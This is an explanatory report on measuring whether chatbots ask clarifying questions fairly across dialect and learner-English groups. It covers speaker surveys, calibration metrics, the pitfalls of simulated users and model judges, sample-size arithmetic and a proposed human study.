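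Two short answers need no reply from the user and, like the question about the date, don't depend on the model reading "been" correctly. They are probably the best choice for this message, but they don't work when the model has to act. A delivery company can't both leave the next parcel next door and take it to the customer's own address.

An assistant can also ask learners clarifying questions in their first language, an option dialect speakers don't have. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants suggested that when he mixed two languages, the assistant could offer to switch to the other one.

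### What speakers say they want

Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE about which English a chatbot should use in seven situations. They could choose Standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching of the user's English, a user-controlled setting, or no preference. Most favoured either Standard English or a user-controlled setting. They tended to prefer Standard English for formal uses such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic matching was more acceptable for completing text messages than in the other situations.

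In a separate task, 228 Black Americans rated AAE written by three models about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and they didn't find it mocking. But the models had real examples of AAE to follow, and a chatbot without them might do worse.

Speakers of other varieties also want a chatbot to sound like an assistant. *DialectLLM* reports that speakers of six varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Scottish English, preferred the assistant's version of a reply in about 81% of comparisons and the version written like a user's message in about 4%.

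A clarifying question should therefore probably be in plain Standard English unless the user has chosen otherwise. It would be presumptuous for a chatbot to ask the customer "When it been closed?", since few of these respondents asked for replies in dialect. Some of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants also felt that an assistant would invade their privacy by mentioning their cultural background. They preferred messages in which the assistant took the blame for the misunderstanding. An assistant could do that by saying "I'm not sure when your account closed" instead of "Your question is unclear," which blames the customer. Wenzel and Kaufman didn't test whether such wording makes people feel better or reply more often.

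None of these surveys asked people whether they would like more clarifying questions. AAE speakers in the voice studies mostly wanted the technology to understand them the first time, so Harrington and colleagues recommend that designers build in recognition of AAE.

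## How can asking and guessing be compared fairly across groups?

To compare groups fairly, evaluators have to separate the clarifying questions users needed from the ones they didn't, and then check whether each user got an answer to what they meant, because how often a system asks clarifying questions overall doesn't measure either.

### Equal ask rates, unequal service

Suppose two groups each send a chatbot 1,000 requests, of which 200 are ambiguous. All the numbers here are invented.

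| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks about ambiguous requests | 60% (120 of 200) | 40% (80 of 200) |
| Model asks about clear requests | 5% (40 of 800) | 10% (80 of 800) |
| Overall ask rate | 16% | 16% |
| Needless questions | 40 | 80 |
| Guesses about ambiguous requests | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong guesses, if half are wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both groups get 160 questions, but group B gets twice as many needless ones and 50% more wrong guesses. The last row assumes the model guesses equally well for both groups. If it reads group B's English poorly and gets 70% of its guesses for that group wrong, the wrong guesses rise to 84, and it will probably misread some of the clear requests too.

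Unequal ask rates can also be fair. If 30% of group B's requests were ambiguous and the model treated both groups the same way, it would ask a clarifying question for 21.5% of all group B's requests (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%). A developer who forced that rate down to 16% would make the service worse.

These sums depend on who decides which requests are ambiguous. Someone who doesn't know African American English (AAE) might label "she be drunk" ambiguous, and a needless question about it would then count in the model's favour.

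### What to count

It is safer to define needless and missed questions by what happens to the user, since an ambiguous request doesn't always need a question.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Needless questions | Requests the model asked about but would have answered correctly anyway |
| Missed questions | Requests the model guessed wrongly but would have got right after asking |
| Intent recovered | Conversations that end with an answer to what the user meant |
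| Turns used | Messages the user had to write, including corrections |
| Reliability of confidence | How closely the model's confidence in its reading matches how often that reading is right |

No single measure is enough, because a model could eventually recover everyone's intent but need one message from group A and four from group B. The right balance also depends on the product. Harvey and colleagues point out that declining to answer a direct question is poor service from a shop's chatbot but may be good service from a tutor.

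Confidence matters because a model that asks when it is unsure can only do so fairly if its doubts are equally reliable for everyone. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's readings into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of readings in bin b and N is the total. The reader who took "been closed" for a mistake was 82% confident in a reading that was right 28% of the time, an error of 54 points.

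A low calibration error isn't enough, though. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 requests right for each group. For group A, it is 90% confident about 50 requests and gets 45 right, and 50% confident about the other 50 and gets 25 right. For group B, it is 70% confident about every request. The calibration error is zero for both groups. But if the model asks whenever its confidence is below 60%, it will ask before 25 of group A's 30 errors and none of group B's.

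*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested Jev, a model designed for tasks such as labelling text, in Indonesian and Indonesia's regional languages. Jev's calibration was no worse in the regional languages, but in all three datasets its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably than in Indonesian. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) argues that models with comparable accuracy can differ in fairness because of how their confidence varies between groups.

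The limited evidence on English dialects doesn't show that calibration is always worse for them. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that Jev would be poorly calibrated on Indian English, but its calibration error there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models tested, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. This result comes from a single task with 266 items, and neither study asked the model what a user wanted.

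### Where the test sentences come from

Authentic text contains phrasing that rules miss, but it comes without a matched version or a record of what the writer meant. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of Gemini's Standard English versions of real tweets. According to the main text, all three gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time. The abstract calls this "91.3% semantic agreement", which could be mistaken for the share of translations that kept their meaning. The tweets' writers never said what they had meant, and few tweets are requests.

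Speakers can instead rewrite requests in their own variety, as they did for Lin and colleagues. This gives natural wording and a known intention, but the original and the rewrite need to be equally casual. Otherwise the test will mix the effects of dialect and formality, as the paired tweets do.

Rule-based conversion is cheap and repeatable, but native speakers who worked on *DialectLLM* found many of the results exaggerated or old-fashioned. An earlier system that had a language model apply the rules turned a question about linen into Irish English as "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" Harvey and colleagues also note that the database behind their converter lists 76 features that are at least occasionally used in Appalachian English, but only 32 for Chicano English. Some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers had to replace them. A larger gap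 for one dialect may therefore partly reflect a longer list of rules.

Conversion can even remove details that a model then needs to ask about. *DialectLLM* describes a guide from earlier research that illustrated a tense rule by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum." Models following the guide learned to drop time expressions, so that "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained." If a request loses its date this way, a model is right to ask for it, but the test will count this as a needless question to a dialect speaker.

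### Can a model play a learner?

In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had five models play learners of English in interviews and compared the results with transcripts of over 400 real speakers. The comparison covered seven first languages, including Korean, Thai and Urdu. One version of the prompt described the first language and gave sample dialogues in it with English translations, while the other gave no valid information about that language.

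The researchers measured how far the models' patterns of use were from the real speakers' for eight features, such as tense agreement and reference words like "she". The table shows some of the distances for GPT-4o, where 0 means a perfect match.

| First language and feature | Without first-language information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, subject–verb agreement | 0.685 | 0.160 |
| Japanese, tense agreement | 0.305 | 0.031 |
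| Korean, speech acts such as requests | 2.268 | 1.241 |
| Cantonese, quantifiers and numerals | 0.136 | 0.367 |
| Urdu, quantifiers and numerals | 0.052 | 0.251 |

The information made GPT-4o match real learners more closely in 45 of the 56 combinations of language and feature. But for quantifiers and numerals, such as "some" and "ten", it made the match worse in all seven languages. This is a serious flaw in a test of clarifying questions, because an answer often depends on a number.

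The method measures how often a feature occurs, not whether the speaker used it correctly. A simulated learner could match the real frequency of tense marking while making different mistakes. GPT-4o also identified the features, including those in its own dialogues. Three doctoral students checked a sample of its labels and judged 84.1% correct.

Gao and colleagues show that models can produce some recognizable learner patterns, such as "Lahore University I study". They didn't test whether simulated learners' sentences are misunderstood as often as real learners' sentences, or whether simulated learners reply to clarifying questions the way real learners do. Simulated learners are therefore useful for finding faults early, but a gap between groups measured with them could be larger or smaller than the real one.

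### Simulated users who reply too well

Suppose a model has trouble understanding an AAE speaker's first message, so it asks a clarifying question. A real user would probably reply in AAE again, but a simulated user might reply in Standard English, which the model understands more easily. If the model understood 95% of the Standard English replies but only 80% of the real ones, the test would overstate how often asking works by 15 percentage points, and only for the dialect group.

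No published study seems to have measured this effect, but there is good evidence that simulated users reply too well in general. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks. People sent short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for a user simulated by GPT-4o. They were polite in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

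*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users wrote predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages.

The error from using simulated users also differs between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 50.6% of shopping tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English (AAE). Success rates with simulated users differed from the real rates by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often for AAE speakers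 (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%), and a clarifying question might prevent that kind of mistake. But the study grouped people by the dialect they said they spoke, not by what they typed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Telling the simulated user to write in dialect may not be enough. *DialectLLM* found that strong models drifted back to Standard English grammar even when told not to, so the researchers had to apply the grammar rules one at a time. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulated user to behave more like the people in their study, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

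### Judges with the same blind spot

Many tests use a second language model to judge whether a chatbot's answer was right, and the judge may misread the request in the same way as the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot misreads 20% of dialect requests and 10% of Standard English requests. If the judge misses half of the dialect errors and none of the Standard English errors, the measured error rate would be 10% for both groups.

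No study seems to have directly tested how model judges score clarifying questions put to dialect speakers. The nearest evidence comes from Mire and colleagues, who found reward models less accurate on AAE. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared whole languages and found that most judges preferred answers in English, and that the language of the answer influenced them more than the language of the question. This preference would matter less in most chatbot tests, where all the answers are in Standard English, but the judge would still have to understand the request.

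Automatic checks of the outcome have problems too. In the customer-service tasks, a program checked whether the final database matched the expected result. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues blame the check, which is partly fair, since an agent may be right to refuse a request. But the participants were playing a role and may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order. A good test should therefore record what the user wants before the conversation starts, and also ask the user about the result afterwards.

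### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the model asks about 10% of one group's ambiguous requests and 15% of another's. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. With different requests from each group, the number needed per group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two ask rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the targets of 5% significance and 80% power. Each group needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680, ambiguous requests. If only a fifth of requests are ambiguous, each group has to send about 3,400 requests in total.

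VagueBench has 250 requests in each condition. Two groups of that size would give only about a 40% chance of detecting this difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the second group's ask rate would have to be nearly 19%.

Matched pairs usually need fewer requests because both versions have the same content. A vague request about a restaurant is likely to prompt a question in either variety, and a pair that gets the same treatment twice adds no noise to the comparison. If d is the share of pairs in which the model asks about only one version, the number of pairs needed is about

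n = 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the model asks about both versions in 8% of pairs, only the dialect version in 7%, and only the Standard English version in 2%, the ask rates are still 15% for dialect and 10% for Standard English. In this case d is 0.09, and the test needs about 275 pairs. If the model's decisions about the two versions were unrelated, d would be 0.22 and the test would need about 680 pairs, so pairing would save nothing.

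Comparing many measures across many groups also makes false positives more likely. Researchers should name their main comparison in advance or correct for the number of comparisons, as Harvey and colleagues did.

### A test with people who know what they meant

The following design would avoid most of these problems. It uses three groups of 60 people: AAE speakers, Singapore English speakers, and Korean speakers with intermediate English.

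Each participant gets 12 situations, shown mainly in pictures and timelines so that there is little Standard English to copy. A timeline might show an account that closed three years ago, with a customer who wants a refund. For another participant, the account closed last week, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Participants type the message they would send to a chatbot, then mark on the timeline what they meant.

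The AAE and Singapore English speakers also write each message in Standard English, keeping it just as casual. For the learners, a bilingual helper asks in Korean what they meant and writes the Standard English version. Three other people who know the variety then read each original message without seeing the timeline. If they disagree about its meaning in a way that would change the answer, the message counts as ambiguous.

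The researchers choose situations in which about half the messages are ambiguous in a pilot, which gives each group about 360 ambiguous pairs. Six messages from one person are likely to resemble each other, so they provide less information than six from different people. If the correlation between one person's messages is a modest 0.05, the 360 pairs provide about as much information as 288 independent ones, just above the 275 in the example.

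The model handles both versions of every message under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model does | Whose reply it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Answers or asks, for up to three exchanges | The writer's |
| Answer only | Answers at once | Nobody's |
| One question | Asks once, then answers | The writer's, in their own English |
| Rewritten reply | Asks the same question, then answers | The writer's, put into Standard English by another speaker |

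If the model asks a question in the free-choice condition, the researchers reuse its first question in the last two conditions so that the writers have less to repeat. After each answer, the writer says whether it fits what they meant, and the researchers compare the answer with the marked timeline. In a separate run, the model states its interpretation and how confident it is.

Comparing the free-choice conversations with the answer-only ones shows which questions were needless, and comparing them with the one-question ones shows where the model should have asked but didn't. The free-choice conversations also show how often the model recovers the user's intent and how many messages the user has to write.

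The results would also suggest what to fix. If the dialect versions have more missed questions, the model should ask more readily. If it still answers wrongly after asking, but answers correctly when given the rewritten reply, it is misunderstanding the user's English, and more questions won't help much. If the wrong answers come with high confidence, lowering the threshold for asking won't catch many of them either.

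The researchers could then run a simulated user and a model judge on the same messages and report, for each group, how well each agrees with the writers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks. Their approach makes sense here only if the simulated users and judges are about equally accurate for every group.
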